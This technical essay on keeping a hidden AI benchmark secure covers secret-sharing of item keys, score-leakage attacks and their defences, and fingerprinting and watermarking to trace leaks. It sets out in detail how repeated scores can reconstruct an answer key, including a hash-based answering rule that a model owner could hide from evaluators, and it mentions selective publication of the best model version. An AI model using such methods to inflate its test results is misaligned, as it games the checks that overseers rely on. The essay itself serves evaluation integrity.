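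A more practical option is to keep shares inside enclaves, as Oasis proposes. Attestation can show that the enclave runs a program that never releases a share in readable form and deletes the old share after each refresh. Everyone then relies on the hardware instead of trusting E. Evaluators should also exclude shares from their routine backups, where old copies could survive for years even if nobody intends to cheat. They don't need these backups because the other evaluators can rebuild a lost share.

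Deletion works best against evaluators that start out honest and become corrupt later. An evaluator that deletes its shares every year and turns corrupt in 2030 has only the 2030 share to sell, while one that planned to cheat from the start will have kept them all.

### Items that somebody has already read

Refreshing the shares protects only unopened items, so it protects less as the evaluators use up the set. It does not erase what readers, authors and former staff remember, or what model owners have logged. With two rounds a year of 50 items each, the evaluators will have opened 400 of the 500 items by the start of the fifth year. A thief who obtains the third share at that point can uncover at most 100 items that nobody has read in testing.

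## What repeated and pooled scores reveal

If the five evaluators send their key shares to an enclave, nobody reads the 500 items during a test, and the enclave releases only the total score. However, every total depends on the answer key. One total reveals very little, but a model owner that collects hundreds of them can work out much of the answer key without seeing a question. Encryption cannot prevent this, because the evaluators publish the scores on purpose. They can only limit how many scores they release, how precise the scores are, and how long each item stays in use.

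### Subtracting one score from another

Suppose a model answers 301 of the 500 items correctly. The evaluators then withdraw one faulty item and correct the score to 300 out of 499. Anyone who compares the two scores learns that the model got that item right, because otherwise the corrected score would be 301 out of 499. Percentages with one decimal place reveal the same thing, since the score falls from 60.2% to 60.1% if the model got the item right and rises to 60.3% if it got it wrong. If the evaluators withdrew ten items at once, the correction would reveal only how many of the ten the model got right.

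This leak does little damage because a withdrawn item no longer counts. But a model owner that has seen the questions can also use subtraction on live items, changing one answer at a time and asking for a new score. If each question has only two possible answers, the owner can recover the whole answer key from one starting score and 499 changes.

Cleverer combinations need far fewer scores. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, cite older results showing that an owner can recover a two-choice key of *n* items from a number of scores proportional to *n*/log *n*. For 500 items, the owner needs at least 56 scores, because each score has only 501 possible values and 55 scores have fewer possible combinations than there are possible keys.

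An owner that has never seen the questions can still change how its model answers some of them. For example, it could make the model answer differently whenever a question mentions enzymes, then tell from the change in the score whether that helped on those questions.

### Adaptive reuse

Most developers would not attack a test this deliberately, but they do use scores to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain why this undermines the usual statistics in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). A confidence interval for a test score assumes that the model does not depend on the test items. This assumption holds for the first version tested but fails under adaptive reuse, which means testing again on the same items after earlier results have influenced the model.

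Testing many models is much less of a problem if the developer finalizes all of them before testing. By a standard statistical bound, 100 such models would all score within about 9 percentage points of their true ability (the share of all similar questions each would answer correctly) on 500 items, with 95% confidence. For 500 models, the margin is only 10 points. The bound does not cover a model that the developer builds after seeing earlier scores.

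Even without adaptation, a developer can gain by testing many versions and publishing only the best. Truong and colleagues cite a press report that Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest. Visitors to that site write their own questions and vote for the better of two answers, so it had no fixed hidden set to learn. Suppose instead that 27 equally good versions, each with a true score of 40%, took the same 500-item test. If their results were independent, the best would score about 44% on average. Versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

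### Building an answer key from random answers

A developer can gain much more by combining the versions than by picking the best. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. On 500 two-choice items, random answers get 250 right on average, give or take about 11. An answer sheet that gets 259 right agrees with the key slightly more often than chance.

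The owner submits 100 random answer sheets and reverses every answer on those that score below 250, so a score of 241 becomes 259. The average sheet now gets about 51.8% of the answers right, which is barely better than guessing. The owner then takes the sheets' majority answer on each item, which is right about 64% of the time with 100 sheets and about 79% with 500.

Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them. An owner could also improve on the simple vote by giving more weight to sheets whose scores are further from 250. The table shows the expected results for 500 items.

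| How the owner combines the sheets | After 100 scores | After 500 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Discards those below 250 | 60% | 71% |
| Reverses those below 250 | 64% | 79% |
| Reverses them and weights every sheet by its score | 67% | 84% |

Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 answers, of which only 4,000 counted towards the public score. The combined sheet scored well above chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000, so its public score did not reflect real ability.

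The attack works even if the questions never leave an enclave, because the owner does not need to know them. Feldman and colleagues point out that attacks that treat each question separately need no access to the test. For example, version 1 of the model could hash each question together with the number 1, then choose the first answer if the hash is even and the second if it is odd. Version 2 would use the number 2, and so on. After 100 scores, the owner builds a final version that recomputes all 100 hashes for each question and takes the majority vote. Evaluators who inspected the model's code might notice such a rule, but the owner could hide it in the parts they cannot read.

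The attack requires repeated scores on the same items, and Blum and Hardt's proof assumes that each score is accurate to within 1/√*n*. For 500 items, that margin is about 4.5 percentage points, so rounding to whole percentages does not stop the attack.

An owner needs fewer scores to raise a better model's result. Suppose a model knows the answers to 300 of 500 questions and is undecided between two options on the other 200. It should score 400, or 80%. If the owner varies only the 200 uncertain answers, the vote after 100 scores raises the total to about 443, or nearly 89%.

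Detailed reports make the attack easier. If the evaluators publish a separate score for each of ten subjects, with 50 items in each, the owner can run the attack on every subject at once. After 100 reports, the simple vote is right about 87% of the time instead of 64%. Wohnig and colleagues want benchmarks to publish subject scores because they are more informative, but publishing them is much safer if the evaluators don't reuse the items.

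### Five evaluators need one budget

If each of the five evaluators has a full copy of the set and lets a model owner request up to 100 scores, the owner can collect 500 scores and raise its vote from 64% to 79%. This can happen without anyone sharing an item or breaking a rule. Unless the evaluators compare records, they may not realise that they have allowed 500 queries in total.

Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, proves a similar result for services in which a language model searches an organisation's private documents. Such a service can add noise to its searches to guarantee that no single account learns much about any document. Burnat shows that several accounts with a fixed number of queries each can learn exactly as much as one account with all their queries combined. The leak grows with the square root of the number of accounts. On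 the standard scale for such guarantees, ten accounts that each stay within a limit of 1 can together reach about 3.16, and fifty about 7.07. The provider cannot see the accounts pooling their results, and Burnat leaves open how to estimate the size of a coalition that disguises its behaviour.

The theorem concerns document searches, but the same reasoning applies to test scores. A limit per account or per evaluator does not limit the total, so the evaluators need one budget for the whole test set. They could keep count in a shared public log like STAR's. They must also watch for owners who submit models under several company names.

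Three-of-five sharing makes it easier to limit the total number of runs, because every run needs shares from three evaluators. If each evaluator contributes to at most 60 runs, the five can support no more than 5 × 60 / 3 = 100. Even if two evaluators ignored their limits, each run would need at least one of the three honest evaluators, so the total could not exceed 3 × 60 = 180. These limits hold only if each run has to open the items afresh, as in the enclave design.

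### Questions with many possible answers

A score reveals less about the answers when each question has many possible answers. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) illustrates this with an attack that needs only one score. The owner answers "1" to every question. If it gets at least as many right as guessing would on average, it keeps those answers, and otherwise it changes them all to "2". On 500 two-choice questions with randomly placed answers, this gets about nine more right than guessing would, but with ten choices per question it gets only about three more.

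Feldman and colleagues prove that the number of scores an owner needs for a given gain grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. With *k* scores, *n* items and *m* equally likely answers per item, the largest possible gain is roughly the larger of √(*k*/(*mn*)) and *k*/*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors. They did not find an efficient attack that reached the √(*k*/(*mn*)) limit, but Acharya and Suresh did.

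Free-text questions tend to leak less through scores than multiple-choice ones. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, a random guess is almost never right, so the scores of random answer sheets reveal little. But the leak depends on how many answers seem plausible. A good model may narrow a question to two candidates, and then the question leaks almost as much as a two-choice one.

Feldman and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their most effective attack started from a good model and chose only between the model's two most likely categories for each photograph. With 5,000 scores on 50,000 photographs, the attack raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the large number of categories helps explain why ImageNet has held up after years of reuse. When other researchers collected new photographs in the same way,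 the best models still did comparatively well. Such an attack also takes some skill, so a well-meaning developer is unlikely to run one by accident.

### Rounding and noise

Evaluators can publish less precise scores. The table shows how well the owner could still reconstruct a 500-item, two-choice key from random answer sheets by weighting each sheet by its published score. The smaller noise level matches the natural variation in a random sheet's score.

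| What the evaluators publish | After 100 scores | After 500 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 67% | 84% |
| Score rounded to the nearest 5 points | 65% | 80% |
| Score rounded to the nearest 10 points | 57% | 66% |
| Pass or fail, with a pass mark of 50% | 64% | 79% |
| Score plus noise that typically shifts it by 2.2 points | 62% | 76% |
| Score plus noise that typically shifts it by 5 points | 57% | 66% |

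Rounding scores to the nearest 5 points hardly helps, because about a quarter of the random sheets still round to something other than 50% and the owner can ignore the rest. Rounding to the nearest 10 points helps more, but it hides most differences between good models. An owner that already knows some of the answers can also get around the rounding by mixing right and wrong answers until its average score lies next to a rounding boundary. Each new sheet then falls on one side or the other, so its rounded score gives the owner as much information as a pass or fail would.

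Noise is harder to evade, but the owner can make up for it with more scores. The owner needs twice as many scores if the noise is 2.2 points, and six times as many if it is 5 points. If the noise is new each time, the owner can also submit the same model repeatedly and average the results. To prevent this, the evaluators could return the first result whenever they recognise a model, although a trivial change to the model might fool them.

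### Publishing only improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard called the Ladder. It publishes a new score only if a competitor beats its own previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. This hides most of the useful information from a competitor who submits random answer sheets. Out of 100 such sheets, only about five on average will set a new record, even without a margin.

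In one version of the method, the margin equals the standard error of the difference between the two models' scores. If the old model is right on 50 items that the new one gets wrong, and the new one is right on about 50 that the old one gets wrong, the margin on a 500-item test is about 2 points. Honest developers lose little by this. Blum and Hardt applied the method to 1,785 submissions from a contest on the website Kaggle and found only small changes in the top ten.

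The Ladder has two known weaknesses. One, which *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) points out, is that it still publishes a real score after every improvement. A competitor can add one feature at a time to its model, note which one caused the latest jump, keep that feature and start again. The resulting model can overfit strongly to the test.

Competitors can also exploit new accounts, because each account's first submission always gets a score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that someone who uses a new account for every submission can run the random-answer attack as before. If the five evaluators each kept a separate Ladder, a model owner would in effect have five accounts, so the evaluators would have to share one record of each owner's best score. The same paper notes that guaranteeing an error of one percentage point takes about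 a million items, because the guaranteed error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of items. By this rule, the error for 500 items is about 13 percentage points.

### A theorem that needs six million items

Buchsbaum and colleagues, who proposed testing models by secure computation in 2018, also proved how many times evaluators could reuse a test. In their method, the evaluators count a model's correct answers, add random noise, compare the result with a pass mark, and publish only "pass" or "fail". Under this rule, *n* items can serve roughly *n*² models, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if each model depends on the earlier results.

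For 500 items, that would suggest 250,000 models, but the theorem applies only to very large tests. It has two settings, α and β. The rule should pass every model whose true score is at least 2α above the pass mark and fail every model at least 2α below it. Models within that margin may get either result. This guarantee holds with probability 1 − 2β. If both settings are 0.05, the margin is 10 percentage points and the probability is 90%.

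The theorem sets three further values in turn:

1. ε = α/13, which is about 0.0038. It limits how much any one item can affect the published results.
2. δ, a very small probability that this limit fails, follows from β = (8δ/ε⁵)(ln(8/δ))² ln(2/ε). This gives about 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁹.
3. *n* = (2/ε²) ln(8/δ), which is about 135,200 × 44.4, or 6.0 million items.

A 500-item test is 12,000 times too small. If the evaluators used the rule anyway, the noise would overwhelm the score. Its scale is √(32*k* ln(1/δ))/ε for *k* models, which is about 9,600 correct answers even for a single model. Since no model can get more than 500 right, the result would be close to a coin toss. (The paper's algorithm compares the number of correct answers with ρ, which the theorem defines as a fraction, so the cut-off has to be *n*ρ. For a pass mark of 60% on 500 items, that is 300.)

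Even with six million items, a condition in the proof holds for only two models. The *n*² describes how the number of models grows as tests become extremely large, and evaluators can't use it to estimate how often they can reuse a test of realistic size.

The theorem assumes the worst case, so a different guarantee may still cover 500 items. Dwork and colleagues offer a simpler argument, which counts the different models an owner might submit. If the owner hears only "pass" or "fail", its second model can depend on one result and its third on two, so there are two possible second models and four possible third models. The evaluators can then apply the ordinary bound as if the owner had submitted all *N* possible models. With 95% confidence, every score on 500 items lies within √(ln(2*N*/0.05)/1000) of the true one.

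| What the owner learns during 100 tests | Possible models | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 100 | 9 points |
| Pass or fail, and testing stops at the third pass | 167,000 | 13 points |
| Pass or fail | 10³⁰ | 27 points |
| Exact score | 10²⁶⁷ | 79 points |

Stopping after a few passes reduces the margin because it rules out most possible sequences of results, which contain more passes. A 13-point margin is too wide to rank leading models, but it could support a claim that a model scores above a low threshold. The guarantee depends on the items being a random sample from a larger pool and on the owner learning about them only from the published results, so it no longer holds if an evaluator leaks some items.

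Dwork and colleagues also describe Thresholdout, a method that reveals less when developers are honest. A developer measures its model on its own practice data. If the hidden score is close to the practice score, the evaluators only confirm that the two agree. Otherwise, they report the hidden score with noise added. The number of confirmations can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, but the number of disagreements can grow only with its square. The five evaluators could publish their retired items as the practice data. They would still need a large hidden set, since constants matter here too.

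### Testing at once or testing together

The surest way to keep scores from revealing the answers to future tests is to retire the items after one use. The owner can still work out the old answers, but they won't help on the next test. The evaluators then have to decide whether to test each model as soon as it appears or wait and test several together.

Wohnig and colleagues discuss this choice for PeerBench, their platform for tests from many contributors. Immediate scoring gives developers quick feedback and lets the platform keep using whatever good tests it has. But models that arrive months apart face different items, and a company may already have seen some of the questions through the testing of its earlier models. PeerBench tests each model once on each live test, but a company could register a slightly changed version as a new model and get another score on the same items.

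Under the alternative, developers register for a fixed testing window, which might last 1, 2, 4 or more days, with each length double the one before. When the window closes, the platform tests all registered models on the same secret items and then publishes the items. This gives the fairest comparison within a group. However, developers have to wait, scores from different windows are harder to compare, and contributors must keep writing new tests or the platform will run out. Evaluators could make windows more comparable by retesting an older model in each one.

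PeerBench is meant to support both methods. It would reserve some tests for the windows and label each score with the method used. The prototype prioritizes immediate scoring, which suits developers who want to improve a model but gives buyers and regulators less reliable evidence.

Testing everyone together does not by itself stop the random-answer attack. In Acharya and Suresh's attacks, the attacker chooses all the queries beforehand and uses the scores only to build the final answers, so an owner could learn as much by entering 100 versions in one window as by taking 100 tests in a row. Retiring the items makes that knowledge useless. The owner could still publish only its best result, so the evaluators should either make it name one version before the window opens or publish every version's score.

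Writing new items is expensive, so evaluators may want to reuse a set a few times before retiring it. With 500 two-choice items, they could publish about seven exact scores, fewer than two per evaluator, before a determined owner could gain 5 percentage points over guessing. Free-text items would allow more scores. A batch of 50 two-choice items, the size of a round in the running example, is too small for even one exact score. An owner that submits random answers and reverses them if fewer than half are right can expect to score nearly 6 points above guessing the next time it faces the same batch.

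## Tracing a leaked test set to the evaluators who leaked it

Encryption no longer protects an item once three evaluators have pooled their shares or one of them has read it during a test. The evaluators can still discourage leaks by making them traceable. Film distributors do this by fingerprinting, or marking each customer's copy slightly differently so that they can trace a pirated copy to the customer who received it.

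### Two wordings for every item

Suppose the dealer writes two versions of each of the 500 items, X and Y, which differ in a small detail. For each item, the dealer tosses a coin for every evaluator to decide which version they get, and records the result. If 20 items later appear on a website in the versions that evaluator A received, the chance that evaluator B received the same 20 versions is about one in a million.

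Two colluders, A and B, can hide better by comparing their copies. Their wordings differ on about 250 items, so they can leak A's version of some and B's version of the rest. On the other 250 items their copies agree, so they can't see the marks and leak those items unchanged. If they split the differing items evenly, the leak matches each of them on about 375 items, compared with about 250 for C, D and E. Any other split makes it match one of them on even more, so the dealer accuses whoever matches best.

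A and B could instead leak only the 250 items on which their copies differ, taking half from each copy. The leak would then match all five evaluators' copies about equally well. But the choice of items still identifies A and B, because their copies differ on every leaked item, while any other two copies differ on about half.

Three colluders can defeat a simple count of matches. On about 375 items, two of them have one wording and the third has the other. If they leak the wording that only one of them has on these items, each colluder matches the leak on about 125 of them, plus the roughly 125 items on which all three have the same wording. Each then has about 250 matches, the same as an innocent evaluator.

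The dealer can still catch them by checking whole groups. If A, B and C made the leak, it must contain their wording wherever all three agree. For any other trio, about 62 items would break this rule. *Worst Case Attacks Against Binary Probabilistic Traitor Tracing Codes* estimates that such checks would take months with 100,000 users and coalitions of four, but with five evaluators the dealer has only ten trios to check.

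### Codes that survive collusion

*Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* (Boneh and Shaw, 1998) shows how to distribute the marks so that the dealer can expose colluders without searching through groups. In the basic version, the dealer secretly sorts the 500 items into four blocks of 125 and hands out the wordings as follows.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
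| A | X | X | X | X |
| B | Y | X | X | X |
| C | Y | Y | X | X |
| D | Y | Y | Y | X |
| E | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Leak by B and D | Y | Half X, half Y | Half X, half Y | X |

Only C's wording changes between blocks 2 and 3. Colluders who lack C's copy cannot tell block 2 items from block 3 items, so the proportion of X in what they leak will be about the same in both blocks. A clear difference would show that C took part. The last row shows no such difference, but the proportion of X jumps between blocks 1 and 2, which points to B, and between blocks 3 and 4, which points to D. Any X in block 1 would point to A, and any Y in block 4 would point to E.

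This works against any number of colluders, but the number of marks grows roughly with the cube of the number of users, which is too many for a film with thousands of customers. *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) introduced a code in which the number of marks grows with the square of the number of colluders and only with the logarithm of the number of users. Tardos also proved that no code can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

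Tardos's dealer assigns versions by tossing biased coins, with a different secret bias for each item. Suppose each evaluator has a 10% chance of getting version X of an item. If the leak contains X, the dealer gives 3 points to every evaluator who has X and takes a third of a point from everyone who has Y. An innocent evaluator scores 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0 on average, whereas a colluder's points add up over many items. Leaking the minority version now backfires, because the three colluders see a two-to-one split but not the bias. On an item like this, they will usually leak the rare X that one of them holds, which earns that colluder 3 points.

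### How many marks the dealer needs

Blayer and Tassa's *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme* gives the length of Tardos's code as 100*c*²⌈ln(1/ε)⌉ marks, where *c* is the largest coalition the code should withstand, ε is the chance of accusing a particular innocent user, and the brackets mean rounding up. For two colluders and an ε of 1%, ln 100 is about 4.6, which rounds up to 5, so the dealer needs 100 × 2² × 5 = 2,000 marks. A 500-item test set with one mark per item provides only a quarter of that.

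Strictly, the formula does not apply to such a small coalition. Tardos's published proof covers seven or more colluders, and he remarked that it could extend down to four. Blayer and Tassa proved that a constant of 85 works for any coalition of two or more, which reduces the 2,000 marks to 1,700. In their simulations, with 100 users and 5 to 20 colluders, a constant below 8 was mostly enough.

Nuida, Fujitsu and colleagues (2009) proved in *An improvement of discrete Tardos fingerprinting codes* that much shorter codes suffice. They use only a few different biases and accuse only the user with the highest score. For two colluders the coins are always fair, so their code is the same as the coin-tossing scheme above. The table gives the marks required for five evaluators, with a 1% error for the group as a whole. This is stricter than a 1% error for each evaluator, so 5/ε replaces 1/ε in Tardos's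 formula.

| Colluders | Tardos's formula | Nuida and colleagues' theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,800 | 91 |
| 3 | 6,300 | 314 |
| 4 | 11,200 | 521 |

One mark per item is therefore enough to trace up to three colluders who leak the whole set. For two colluders, even 91 marks is a cautious estimate. A direct calculation shows that with 50 marks, the number in one batch, the best match would be an innocent evaluator only about 0.3% of the time.

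For very large coalitions, later work reduced the constant in Tardos's formula from 100 to about 4.9. The theoretical minimum is about 1.4, according to *Dynamic Traitor Tracing for Arbitrary Alphabets* (2012).

### Paraphrasing and framing

All these codes assume that colluders cannot alter a mark they cannot see. That is more realistic for films than for text, because a language model could quickly paraphrase all 500 items and erase most marks in the wording. Nuida and colleagues allow for some changes to hidden marks, but for two colluders their proof can cover changes to at most about 12% of the hidden marks. That is about 6% of all the marks, since two colluders can't see about half of them.

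Marks in the content are harder to remove. For example, A's version might ask for 17 × 23 and B's for 17 × 24. An ordinary paraphrase keeps the numbers, and anyone who changes them has to work out a new answer.

Nuida and colleagues also assume that colluders never see an innocent user's copy. Under a plain three-of-five rule, A, B and C could open all five copies and publish E's copy to frame E. To prevent this, the dealer could encrypt each copy first with a key that only its evaluator holds, then with the item keys that all five share. Any three evaluators could still run a test, but A, B and C could read only their own three copies. This scheme combines published components, and no AI benchmark is known to use it.

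### When evaluators sell shares

Two evaluators cannot open the items by themselves, but they could sell their shares to someone who hopes to buy a third. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) introduced traceable secret sharing to deter such sales. In its scheme, a seller always risks exposure, with evidence that a court can examine. The scheme relies on a secure two-party computation protocol.

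In *Traceable Secret Sharing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024) treat what the colluders sell as a box, such as a computer program, that contains fewer shares than the threshold. A buyer who enters the missing shares gets the secret. The investigator can enter any numbers and see the output, but cannot look inside the box.

In the toy example, an investigator can identify the sellers from the box's results. A box with A's and B's shares, 2 and 3, takes C's share of 14 and computes 3×2 − 3×3 + 14 = 11. If the investigator enters 15 instead of 14, the result rises by 1. A box with D's and E's shares would multiply C's share by 10, so the same change would raise the result by 10.

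| Shares in the box | Rise in the result (modulo 17) |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A and D | 15 |
| A and E | 3 |
| B and D | 9 |
| B and E | 12 |
| D and E | 10 |

The box cannot detect that 15 is a false share, because a curve of the permitted kind fits any three points. This toy box follows Shamir's formula exactly, but a real seller might build one that works differently. Boneh and colleagues' tracing methods do not require the investigator to know how the sellers built the box. The shares in these methods are twice as long as the secret, so 500 keys of 32 bytes would need 32 kilobytes per evaluator. Hoffmann (2024) notes that share size in the 2021 scheme grows with the square of the secret's size.

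The investigator also has to be able to reset the box. Farràs and Guiot (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, prove an impossibility result for boxes that remember earlier queries. For instance, a seller who runs the box as an online service could notice two nearly identical requests and refuse the second. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier schemes also assume the dealer handed out valid shares, and add a way to check this. Farràs and Guiot (2025) extend tracing beyond simple thresholds to rules such as requiring two laboratories and either D or E.

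A box can be traced only if it contains fewer than three shares. Three sellers can recover the key and hand it over instead, and because the key is identical whoever recovers it, it can't be traced to them.

### Finding the marks in a trained model

If D secretly sends its items to a model owner, a leaked copy may never appear in public. The evaluators would then have to look for signs of the items in the model's behaviour.

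*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) uses a language model to rephrase each question. At every step, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into green and red, and the program makes the green ones more likely. A typical boost of 2 raises a green token's chance of being chosen over an equally likely red one from 50% to 88%. A model trained on the rephrased questions picks up some of this preference for green tokens, and a tester who has the key can measure it.

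*STAMP Your Content* (2025) makes several watermarked versions of each item, releases one and keeps the others secret. If a model consistently assigns a higher probability to the released wordings than to the secret ones, it has probably trained on them. In a comparison with a boost of 2 and four repetitions of the test items, STAMP produced low p-values, but the green-token method failed to detect the training. The green-token method also works only if the suspect model splits text into tokens the same way as the rephrasing model. A tester who uses STAMP and acts only on p-values below 0.001 should wrongly flag about one clean model in a thousand.

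STAMP needs the probabilities a model assigns to given text, which evaluators often cannot get from a commercial API. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) presents a watermark that an auditor can detect from a model's chat answers alone, with statistical guarantees. It also explains that several older tests are hard to use because they require comparable questions the model has never seen, and that another fails if a developer shuffles the items, because it looks for their original order.

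The five evaluators could use their different copies much as STAMP does. If a model assigned a higher probability to A's wording than to the alternative on 300 of the 500 items, that count would be more than four standard errors above the 250 expected by chance. A general preference for smoother wording would not explain this, because coin tosses decided which version of each item A received. No published experiment is known to have traced a leak among evaluators this way, and paraphrasing the items before training could weaken the signal.

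### What a match proves

A match with A's copy shows which copy leaked, but not whether A leaked it deliberately. An intruder could have stolen it, or an employee could have sold it without A's knowledge. If A has run the items through an API, the model owner may have trained on its own logs.

The evaluators could distinguish the last case by using a separately marked copy for each API test. Going from five copies to 25 would raise the number of marks for two colluders only from 91 to 108. But the models would then take slightly different tests. On a 500-item test, two copies with random wordings would differ on about 250 items. If one wording of every item were 10 percentage points easier than the other, most of these differences in difficulty would cancel out, and the expected scores would typically differ by about 0.3 points. This is small compared with the test's standard error of about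 2 points.

Rewording can do more damage to individual items. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, models scored about the same on every rephrased version of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, even when 80% of the tokens were green. This suggests that simple questions can be reworded safely, but a small change to a difficult mathematics problem can make it trivial or unsolvable. Someone would therefore have to check 1,000 versions instead of 500.

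The dealer knows every copy, so it could also leak E's copy. Asymmetric fingerprinting addresses this by keeping the dealer from learning exactly which copy each recipient has. *Communication Optimal Tardos-Based Asymmetric Fingerprinting* builds such a scheme from Tardos's codes, and its security model also covers accusations that the accuser later has to withdraw.

Nuida and colleagues' method always produces an accusation, even if the leak came from an item author and all five evaluators are innocent. The evaluators should therefore also require a minimum number of matches. With 500 fair coin tosses, an innocent evaluator would match on more than 300 items only about once in 300,000 cases.

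Blayer and Tassa consider a false accusation much worse than a missed pirate, because pirates tend to reoffend and will eventually get caught. They suggest that a distributor might accept a 50% chance of missing the culprits each time. That makes less sense for a hidden test, which a single leak can spoil. The evaluators can retire leaked items without knowing who leaked them, but they need other evidence, such as access records or payments, before they expel A or keep its deposit.
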